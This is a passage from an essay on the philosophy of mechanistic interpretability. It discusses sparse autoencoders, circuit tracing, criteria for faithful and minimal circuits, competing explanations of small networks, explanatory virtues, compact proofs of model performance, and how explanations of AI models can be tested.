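where each d is a direction of length 1, each f is a strength that cannot be negative, and c is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second term penalises large total strength, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

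Suppose a layer has two neurons. Cat faces activate only the first, car fronts activate only the second, and cat legs activate both equally. If both activations are 1 and c is zero, a sparse autoencoder can reproduce them exactly by using either the direction for legs with a strength of 1.41, or the directions for faces and cars with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. The penalty favours the first option because its total is lower. This is wrong if the photograph shows a cat's face next to a car, but it will usually be right if such combinations are rare. A sparse autoencoder therefore relies on the assumption that only a few internal features are active at a time.

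In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model. According to Rabiza, they trained autoencoders on 8 billion records of a layer's activations and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 internal features. Some responded to DNA sequences, some to legal language and others to text in Hebrew. A human judge who did not know which were which found the internal features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In a second test, one language model described each internal feature in words, and another used the description to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were more accurate for internal features than for neurons.

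The researcher chooses how many internal features the autoencoder has. With fewer, there might be a single feature for legal language, and with more, separate ones for contracts and court rulings. Rabiza counts this as an advantage, because different audiences want different amounts of detail. Because the researcher chooses the number of features, it does not measure how many parts the network has.

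The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 left two large gaps in the range of angles they covered. Gorton (2024) later ran the same tool, sparse autoencoders, on the network's early layers and found curve detectors missing from the known family. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The original study had evidently found real parts but missed others because it mostly examined neurons one at a time.

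### Tracing an answer through a language model

Listing a model's internal features only decomposes it. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how the features combine. In 2025, Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing*, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate what the model's layers of neurons compute, then built a *replacement model* that uses this network's features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributed to activating others and to the output.

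In one example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that favour naming a capital city to raise the probability of "Austin". A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model then answered Sacramento.

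Each arrow connects steps inside the model and suggests an intervention that could prove it wrong, which lessens the worry that these attribution scores have the same faults as scores for input features. The Sacramento result would be surprising if the model had only stored the pair "Dallas, Austin". It is also good evidence for the label "Texas", which a person chose after looking at text that activates the features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. An ablation can show that the thing inside matters even if the researchers have misread what it represents. Replacing it with something that should represent California also tests their reading, because the model should then answer with California's capital, as it did.

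Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among these successes, and even they have gaps. *Attention heads* are components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. The replacement model reuses the original run's attention patterns, which set the positions each head draws on, so the graph can show that information about Dallas moved to the end of the prompt but not why the head drew on that position. The replacement features also do not exactly reproduce the original activations. The researchers add the difference back as an error term, which makes the output match the original model's but has no interpretation. The graph explains little of an answer if much of the influence on it passes through error terms.

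### Three tests of a circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced three tests of a proposed circuit in a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The first test, *faithfulness*, asks whether the circuit can do the job without the rest of the network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) measures it as

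( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m is the average score on the task, C is the circuit alone, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every attention head ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3, and the ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.75.

A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything in the network that contributes to the task. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full network and comparing how the two then behaved. If the circuit is complete, they should behave alike whichever components are removed. A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing unnecessary. The simplest test is to remove one component at a time and check that the circuit performs worse each time.

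Completeness and minimality can conflict when a network has redundant parts. Suppose majority network B only has to return 1 for the input (1,1,1). Any one of its three products, ab, ac and bc, is enough to do this. Removing a product means setting it to zero.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal by the simple test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | Yes | No | Yes |
| ab and ac | Yes | No | No |
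| ab, ac and bc | Yes | Yes | No |

No circuit for this task passes all three tests. The product ab is enough to produce the output, and nothing in that circuit is superfluous. But after ab is removed, the full network still outputs 1, while the circuit outputs 0. All three products together behave exactly like the network, but removing any one of them changes nothing, so each fails the simple test of minimality.

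Real networks have spare parts too. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that contribute little until someone ablates the heads that normally supply the name, and then partly take over their role. A complete circuit must include these spare heads, so Wang and colleagues used a weaker test of minimality, in which a component belongs in the circuit if removing it matters after some other set of components has been removed. All three products pass this test, since each one matters once the other two are gone.

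This resolves the conflict in principle but makes testing much harder. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which form about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The weaker definition also includes parts that never affect the output in the undamaged network. That seems right for an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour, because she needs to know about every backup. But a backup that did nothing doesn't help explain why the network gave a particular answer, just as a weight multiplied by zero doesn't.

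The choice of task also affects whether a circuit passes the tests. Over all eight possible inputs, each product matters at least once. For (1,1,0), for example, only ab is 1. The circuit with all three products therefore passes every test, including simple minimality. Researchers who study only a narrow set of prompts may conclude that a component is superfluous when a wider set would show its function.

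*MINAR* (2026) uses a related pair of measures on a network trained to carry out textbook procedures, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route. It tests whether a circuit is *sufficient* by running the circuit alone, and whether it is *necessary* by running the network without it. The product ab, for example, is sufficient but not necessary for returning 1 for (1,1,1). The network in *MINAR* has 99,712 connections, and the largest circuits studied contain 500 of them. Because the textbook procedures are well understood, people know in advance which circuits should share parts, which they don't know for most of what a language model does. Dijkstra's method and two others, Prim's and Bellman-Ford, all use the lengths or costs of the links between points, and their circuits overlap considerably, as expected.

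Faithfulness and minimality can also conflict. If a circuit gets most of its performance from a few large weights and the rest from thousands of small ones, any cutoff sacrifices either brevity or accuracy. A faithfulness score of 0.75 doesn't show whether the missing quarter is noise or a second mechanism that handles the difficult cases.

### Is a network a mechanism at all?

Some philosophers would object to calling these explanations mechanistic, because a mechanism has physical parts in particular places. On Craver's strict view, a complete mechanistic explanation must describe every relevant part and activity, without gaps or placeholders. The nodes of a network are usually not separate physical things. An ordinary chip calculates thousands of them with the same circuitry, and the same network can run on a different chip. These philosophers would say that the network is a piece of mathematics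 and that the real mechanism is the computer running it.

Rabiza first replies that a description of a network's parts is what Piccinini and Craver call a *mechanism sketch*, which leaves out some physical detail on purpose. The sketch still constrains the hardware, since any machine that runs the network must have enough distinct states to distinguish the network's values. Rabiza also replies that philosophers already accept functional mechanisms, which they identify by what the parts are for. For example, a Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a device that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. One can explain what it computes by describing these parts and how they work together, even if nobody ever builds it.

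The second reply may not persuade a strict mechanist, who could say that explaining an imaginary machine is mathematics. But the networks people want explained run on physical computers. When an engineer overwrites an activation, she changes a physical state, which changes the output. At any given moment, a node is a physical part, though a scattered and temporary one. Biologists also accept parts with no fixed material, such as cells, which persist while their molecules constantly change.

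The objection has some force where hardware affects behaviour. Rabiza mentions running a large language model on a smartphone, and concedes that his strategy will usually miss faults caused by the interaction of software and hardware. An engineer who gets different answers from the same weights on two machines also needs the computer scientist's mechanism. The type of chip makes no difference in the examples of CLIP's labelled apple and the capital of Texas, which on Woodward's view is a good reason to leave it out of the explanation.

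### Complex systems and the choice of parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make a more practical objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, in which many components interact. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think that working upwards from a model's smallest components is an equally unpromising way to understand it. They would start instead from properties of the whole model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Rabiza discusses, raised a similar doubt in 2020, arguing that a map of a program's parts helps less when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as the neurons of a deep network.

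Kästner and Crook answered an earlier form of this objection. They say that nobody proposes to examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one. Researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters, and the same pattern often recurs, as the design of the curve detectors does. A description can also be useful without specifying individual weights. If researchers lack the right concepts for what they find, they can invent some, as biologists have repeatedly done. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain, but they have far less access to it than engineers have to a network.

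Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is "reductionist", because mechanisms exist at many levels. An ecologist who explains a fall in the number of rabbits by the arrival of foxes describes a mechanism, and she need not regard the rabbits' cells as more real or important than the rabbits. The weather example itself supports this reply, since meteorologists explain storms by fronts and areas of low pressure, which are parts of the atmosphere that have characteristic activities and are much larger than molecules. The approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend may therefore be compatible with mechanistic explanation at a high level.

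But this doesn't show that a network has a suitable level. Some behaviour may depend on thousands of weak influences that don't group into anything describable, so that any account short enough to follow would be inaccurate. Philosophical argument cannot rule this out. The curve circuit shows that 50,000 parameters can follow a simple design, at least if one ignores small weights and the neurons' sensitivity to tiny changes. Circuit tracing produced insight on a minority of prompts. Its failures could mean that the remaining answers have no simple mechanism, or that the replacement model divided the network into the wrong parts, and we can't tell which from the failures alone.

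Williams and colleagues think a network has no single correct set of parts, so they disagree with researchers who speak of carving networks "at their joints". Biologists divide an animal into organs for one purpose and into cells for another, and neither division is the complete one. A researcher trying to detect deception in a model may likewise need different parts from one trying to predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how closely it mirrors a network's "real" structure.

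This is convincing about levels, but it overstates the contrast with real structure. A decomposition supports intervention only if the network has the causal relations it describes. The hypothesis that network B adds a and b fails the interchange test whatever the researcher's purpose. Williams and colleagues also insist that researchers demonstrate what each supposed part does to the behaviour of the whole. This already excludes many decompositions, but more than one may remain. Organs and cells are compatible because organs consist of cells, but two proposed mechanisms could divide a network at the same level in incompatible ways and still predict the results of every experiment run so far.

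## Criteria for preferring one explanation to another

Something similar happened when two teams studied how the same kind of network combines permutations, which are ways of reordering a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one and then another always has the same effect as some single permutation. For example, swapping the first two objects twice leaves the row as it was. Given any two permutations, the network had to output the single permutation with the same effect.

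Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network stores a matrix for each permutation, multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each of the 120 possible answers. On their account, this comparison gives its highest value for the correct answer. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, and ablating the rest did not worsen its predictions.

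Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". On their account, a typical neuron responds to where one object ends up. It adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position. There are 25 pairings of object and position, and neurons for all of them together identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the network.

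*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. Weights fit both earlier descriptions if and only if they come from such a set. The earlier accounts lacked a precise picture of how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The new account also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The common family needs only 25 neurons, one for each pair drawn from its five vectors, while the rare one has at least ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

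So nobody had to choose between the two accounts. But passing intervention tests had not shown that either was complete. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the second account cannot apply, and the effects were in the same direction as before. They concluded that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but gave only weak support for the second account.

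### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations are not always parts of a better one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to search exhaustively for explanations of it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, including "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". A mechanistic explanation should identify which of these the network computes, and where.

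Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found that 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logical operation that each neuron in a circuit might perform. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "true", but AND if we count only 2 as "true". Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but an average of 535.8 per circuit remained, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

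They also searched in the opposite direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to find neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. This produced another 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its results.

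These totals overstate the disagreement. A circuit only had to reproduce the outputs by itself, so many of the 85 might fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network with redundant components may run it in both. They suggest that a stricter standard would require a causal reason for leaving components out. But this would not help choose among the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, which disagree about what the same neurons compute.

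One could also accept all the explanations, as long as each lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. The comparison doesn't fully fit the XOR circuits, because two circuits made of different neurons can give different predictions about what will happen when somebody removes one of those neurons. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour therefore needs to know which circuit is right.

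*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines what it means for an explanation to be right. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it predicts the model's outputs, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its steps match the model's internal steps. The explanation "add the three inputs and check whether the total is at least two" is behaviourally faithful to both majority networks. It is explanatorily faithful only to network A, because network B multiplies pairs of inputs.

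An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every model has a single ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", for others to match. Even if they are right, this does not help a researcher choose among 535 readings of a circuit. She must translate each reading into activations before she can compare them, and the readings differ precisely in how they translate activations into "true" and "false". Researchers may also lack the evidence to identify the ur-explanation.

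### From valid explanations to good ones

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), addresses which of two competing explanations a researcher should prefer. It starts with four conditions that any explanation in mechanistic interpretability must meet to be *valid*. The explanation must be about the model itself, rather than, say, the procedure that samples answers from it. It must also refer to entities that exist inside the model, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

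These conditions exclude many kinds of explanation, including heatmaps and counterfactual explanations, because they don't trace the steps between input and output. The conditions seem acceptable as a definition of one field, but not as a general test of explanations of AI. A rejected applicant who learns that savings of 10,000 would have been enough has learned something true, testable and relevant without being told about the model's internals.

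A complete record of a network's calculation, with every weight and activation, also meets these conditions, because it is about the model, refers to real entities, traces every step and is easy to check. It is essentially the deduction that Erasmus and colleagues defended. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this "straightforward explanation" is valid but deny that it is good. It is enormously complex, uses no general principle and predicts nothing new. By their own definition it is also perfectly faithful, so a researcher who already has the weights needs criteria other than validity and faithfulness to decide what else to look for.

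To choose among valid explanations, they turn to *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them. The basic one is accuracy, the probability that an explanation E gives to the data x that it was made to fit:

accuracy(E) = P(x | E)

A second formula measures how far E ties separate observations x₁ to xₙ together:

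co-explanation(E) = log₂ { P(x | E) / [ P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ] }

Suppose an image classifier mistakes an apple with a written label for a phone, and makes the same kind of mistake with a labelled orange. One explanation treats the mistakes as unrelated and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the pair has a probability of 1/4. Another also gives each a probability of 1/2 but traces both to the same neurons, so that they always occur together and the pair has a probability of 1/2. Co-explanation is then log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit, for the second explanation and zero for the first.

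The formula works well for uncertain observations but badly for an exact explanation. The rule "any two are enough" covers all eight cases of the majority task, which seems a good example of explaining things together. But it predicts each case with certainty, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1 and its co-explanation is zero. A list of the eight correct outputs also scores zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a high score isn't enough. Conspiracy theories are unusually good at connecting scattered facts, and fail mainly because they need so many extra assumptions to do so.

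*Fruitfulness* is the probability that E gives to data that were not available when somebody devised it:

fruitfulness(E) = P(new data | E)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from physics is Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun before Arthur Eddington measured it in 1919. The obvious counterpart in machine learning is performance on examples not used in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give their highest grade only to methods that reward predictions about cases chosen to make the explanation fail.

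One can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of entities it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows, or the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it.

The last important virtue is being *hard to vary*, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia refutes it. But one could replace Demeter with another goddess, or sadness with anger, and predict exactly the same thing. The modern explanation cites the tilt of the earth's axis, and changing the tilt changes the predicted seasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score

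hv(E) = log₂ accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is the explanation's complexity in bits. Suppose somebody adds an exception to an explanation. The exception takes 10 bits to state and raises the logarithm of the accuracy by 6 bits. The score then changes by 6 − 10 = −4, so the exception isn't worth having. If it had raised the logarithm by 12 bits, the score would have risen by 2, which would show that the original explanation was not hard to vary.

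### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their framework to sparse autoencoders, circuits, *clustering* and *compact proofs*. Clustering sorts a model's inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a guarantee about how often the model is right.

| Method | Virtues they credit it with | Faults they find |
| --- | --- | --- |
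| Clustering | Testable; a researcher can choose how simple to make it | Traces no causes; usually inaccurate; may predict new cases badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable; accuracy and simplicity; one set of internal features accounts for all activations in a layer | Easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the output and researchers can always add more |
| Circuits | Testable; accuracy under interventions; some pressure towards simplicity | Researchers study each circuit alone and rarely appeal to general principles |
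| Compact proofs | Accuracy and simplicity, which the method measures directly; precision | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger models |

Two people made these judgements by grading the methods with a written rubric of up to three levels. They did not calculate the scores that their formulas define. Compact proofs received the best grades, and Jaburi had helped to develop them as a co-author with Wu and colleagues. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the other methods, because a compact proof evaluates an explanation, such as a circuit, that has already been found by other means.

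### Proving accuracy with less work

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove how well it performs without trying every input. This is the idea behind compact proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 151 small networks trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of the almost 17 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of the network.

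Each network had a single attention head. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends mostly to large numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using different parts of this explanation, they wrote 102 programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the programs use the values that would lower accuracy the most. The network's actual accuracy is therefore never below the calculated minimum, though it may be well above it.

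| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths through the network and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation to simplify each path as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy loses less than 5 percentage points and needs about four million times fewer operations. In general, shorter proofs used more understanding of the network, and they seemed to guarantee more accuracy when that understanding was more faithful. The third strategy loses more because the explanation is not exact. Each component deviates from it slightly, and when researchers don't know how the deviations combine, their proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to proofs about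 larger networks.

Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare explanations of the permutation networks. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which this network favours the correct answer over any other. The program then calculates how far the real network could depart from the ideal one. If the margin is 5 and the departure can change it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the departure could change it by 6, the proof does not guarantee a correct answer for that input, even if the network gives one.

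Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds per network on average, and the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but its average guarantee was 50.4 per cent because it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. Many of the networks for which it failed departed from the explanation in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify. The program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

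That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier account is partly correct and that turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, so a better program might have given a better guarantee. A high guarantee is more informative, since it is hard to see how a program could obtain one with so little computation from a badly mistaken account of the weights. But the method needs a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply. It also does not ensure a unique explanation, since two different accounts of a network could lead to equally short and tight proofs.

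### Does simplicity indicate truth?

Most people would agree that accurate predictions, especially new ones, count in favour of an explanation. It is much less obvious that simplicity does, and network B is a small counterexample. "Add the inputs and check whether the total is at least two" is shorter than a description with three products, and both fit every output. A researcher who had only the outputs and preferred the simpler description would be wrong about how network B works. She would discover her mistake by running an interchange intervention, but she would then have identified the mechanism from the intervention rather than from simplicity.

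The simplicity of an explanation can be evidence for it only if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. The permutation networks offer some support for this, since Wu and colleagues report that the more neurons a family of matrices needs, the less often networks learn it. But a mechanism that uses few neurons doesn't necessarily have a short description. Wu and colleagues' explanation is also more detailed than either of the two it replaced. And a preference for simplicity would have led researchers to leave the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small out of their explanation.

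Different measures of simplicity can also rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has 1,024 internal features and describes an activation pattern with five of them, while another has 65,536 and uses four. The second description is simpler if we count active features, but it takes more bits. Identifying each feature takes 10 bits in the first autoencoder and 16 in the second, so the descriptions take 5 × 10 = 50 bits and 4 × 16 = 64 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits, partly because this gives researchers a reason to stop adding features to the autoencoder. Räz doubts that any single measure is enough, because simplicity is several different things and has no formal characterisation.

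Even an agreed measure of simplicity might not tell us which explanation to prefer. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation of their networks. They ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation merely because it involves one more node. If simplicity is only weak evidence of truth, we should not dismiss it on those grounds, at least while there are experiments left to run.

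The hard-to-vary score has the same problems because it combines simplicity and accuracy rather than measuring a truly separate virtue. With its sign reversed, the score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to state the data once the explanation is known. Statisticians have long used this total, called the description length, to choose between hypotheses. A checklist that scores accuracy, simplicity and being hard to vary separately therefore counts accuracy and simplicity twice.

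The definition adds a comparison with nearby explanations, but this doesn't capture Deutsch's idea either. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the myth's accuracy and length about the same, so the score doesn't change. If an explanation is hard to vary whenever no small edit *raises* its score, this edit does not count against the myth. If every small edit must *lower* the score, the myth fails, but so does any explanation containing a word that could be replaced with an equally short synonym.

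Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention another test in an appendix, which they adapt from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. It asks whether there is any independent reason to believe an amendment, and measures the lack of one by

P(H) − P(H | E, B)

where H is the amendment, E the original explanation and B the background knowledge. Suppose a curve detector fails to respond to one photograph, and a researcher suggests that it ignores curves in the lower left corner. Taken alone, this might have a probability of 0.2. But a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in an image, so the probability given that knowledge might be only 0.01. The amendment then scores 0.19, which marks it as ad hoc however short it is and however well it fits. This seems closer to what a sceptical colleague would ask than the hard-to-vary score does.

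### Who decides how much detail is enough?

Trading accuracy against length requires deciding how much accuracy justifies a longer explanation. Søgaard's weighted sum of size and discrepancy leaves the weights open. The hard-to-vary score fixes them by requiring each added bit of explanation to improve accuracy by at least one bit. This weighting isn't neutral, because its effect depends on how much data the researcher happens to collect. Suppose the 10-bit exception gained its 6 bits of accuracy on 100 cases. On 1,000 similar cases it would gain about 60 bits, and the score would rise by about 50 instead of falling by 4.

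In most sciences, the cost of collecting data limits how much detail the score can favour. A network can produce as many outputs as researchers request, so any detail that improves predictions even slightly will eventually raise the score by more than its added complexity lowers it. With enough cases, the score would favour the complete list of the network's weights over any shorter, less accurate description. To prevent this, somebody has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and the weightings Søgaard leaves open at least make that decision visible.

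Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different goals may weigh the virtues differently, but also say that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most overall. These views are hard to hold together without qualification, because an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs a long explanation that includes every backup component, while a teacher who wants to show students how a network can recognise curves has good reason to leave the backups out.

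Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework is pluralist in that it combines several lists of virtues, but it applies them to only one kind of explanation. Räz's pluralism goes further, because he thinks that people ask different kinds of question about machine learning and that these call for different kinds of answer. For example, many large networks do well on new data despite having so many parameters that one would expect them to fit their training data too closely. An explanation of this would probably be statistical and cover whole classes of networks. It might not trace the causes inside any particular model, in which case Ayonrinde and Jaburi could not count it as valid. This is a problem for them because they also want the field to find general principles, and they compare researchers who only catalogue internal features to biologists who name beetles without studying how they evolved.

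Räz thinks there are limits on which explanations are acceptable, and he hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. He also warns that fitting some philosophical theory of explanation does not show that an explanation of a model is good, since philosophers disagree about which theory is right. The same caution applies to judging an explanation good because it scores highly on a list of virtues.

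In Räz's view, every explanation must be grounded in facts and people must be able to grasp it, and these two requirements are in tension. Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend all their explanatory virtues to serve the first. They mention, as a possible addition, that people should be able to use one part of an explanation without working through the whole. Without something like this, description length is a poor guide to what people can grasp, since a compressed file is shorter than the original but much harder to read.

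Simplicity is therefore easier to defend as a help to the reader than as a sign of truth. If that is its main purpose, a researcher should not let it make up for errors, as a weighted sum allows. She could instead decide which errors matter for her purpose, discard the explanations that make them, and choose the most manageable of the rest. Räz accepts deliberate simplifications, which are normal in science, if people label them. He notes that these labels tend to disappear when others repeat the explanation, and that a full list of what a simple account leaves out could overwhelm a lay reader just as the full explanation would. He suggests having an expert explain the gap to each reader according to her goals, although this would take far more work than giving everyone the same sketch.

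## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can be simple, precise and easy to use, and still be false of the model. For most trained models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so there is nothing to compare a proposed one with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Developers often work around it by picking a formal property, optimising their own method for it, and then scoring rival methods on the same property, even if those methods had a different purpose. Schuster and Boge quote a critic who says that such benchmarks become "advertisement space rather than an objective standard".

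For some models, engineers know at least part of the correct explanation because they compiled a program they wrote into the network's weights or trained the model to have a hidden behaviour of their choice. But a method that works on these models may fail on ordinary ones, whose computations nobody planned.

Researchers can test an explanation of a network without already knowing the correct one. If the explanation implies that changing an input or an activation will have a particular effect on the output, anyone with access to the network can make the change and check the result. Scientists also test explanations of cells and storms without knowing the correct ones in advance.

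### Predictions that could fail

Boge and Mosig argue that explanations built on the outputs of XAI methods should be testable in this way. They follow the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks that an explanation is scientifically suspect unless it provides testable predictions. They take their warning from evolutionary biology, where Gould and Lewontin complained that some biologists look for a use for every trait and, with enough effort, always find one. People can tell similar stories about heatmaps, saying that the model recognises dogs by their ears if a map highlights the ears, or that it has learned where dogs live if the map highlights the grass.

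A useful test has to distinguish an explanation from its rivals. James Lind's trial of lemons against scurvy could not show whether any citrus juice would cure the disease or whether the cure depended on a fragile substance in fresh lemons, so the navy could not know that boiling the juice would ruin the remedy. Each time boiled juice failed to cure scurvy, the failure was evidence against the idea that any citrus juice works.

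To measure how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what people already know, Boge and Mosig use a formula from Schupbach and Sprenger:

power = [ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ]

Explanatory power lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that after Lind's trial two hypotheses are equally likely: that only a fragile substance in the juice prevents scurvy, and that any juice does. Sailors given boiled juice have a 0.9 probability of getting scurvy under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. If they get scurvy, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and if they stay well, it falls to 0.1. Its power to explain the scurvy is therefore (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the second hypothesis's power is −0.8. Both hypotheses would have zero power to explain another successful trial with fresh lemons, because they predict it equally well.

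Boge and Mosig discuss a case from pharmacology in which Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict whether a compound acts on one target in the body or on two. The team used Shapley values to find the chemical features behind the two-target predictions, and in several compounds these features together formed a caffeine molecule. This suggested the hypothesis that caffeine, as part of a larger molecule, causes some compounds to act on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. To test it, the team searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different class of caffeine-containing molecules that also acted on both targets.

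Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. This seems too generous, because a search for published confirmation is a weaker test than an experiment that could either support or refute the explanation. They describe a better test themselves, which compares many varied chemicals that contain caffeine with many that don't.

The literature search also tested a claim about chemistry rather than about the models. The molecules in the 2008 study would act on both targets even if Feldmann's models had ignored caffeine. The models' mistakes were better evidence of how they made predictions. A few compounds in the data contained caffeine but acted on only one target, and the models misclassified almost all of them, as expected if caffeine pushed their predictions toward two targets. Altering the caffeine features in the input and running the models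 again would test this directly.

A similar gap appears in a case that Boge and Mosig do regard as an explanation of a model. A network classified tissue images as tumorous, and a heatmap highlighted certain regions. Researchers then stained the tissue and found that the highlighted regions matched the tumours. This is good evidence that the network responds to the right regions. But if the tumours were also brighter than the surrounding tissue, the network might be responding to the brightness, and staining would not reveal that.

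### Two kinds of consistency

It is worth checking whether an explanation is consistent. Schuster and Boge think this is generally the only available way to increase trust in an explanation when there is no correct one to compare it with, but they overlook the experiments anyone can run on a model. They propose two criteria.

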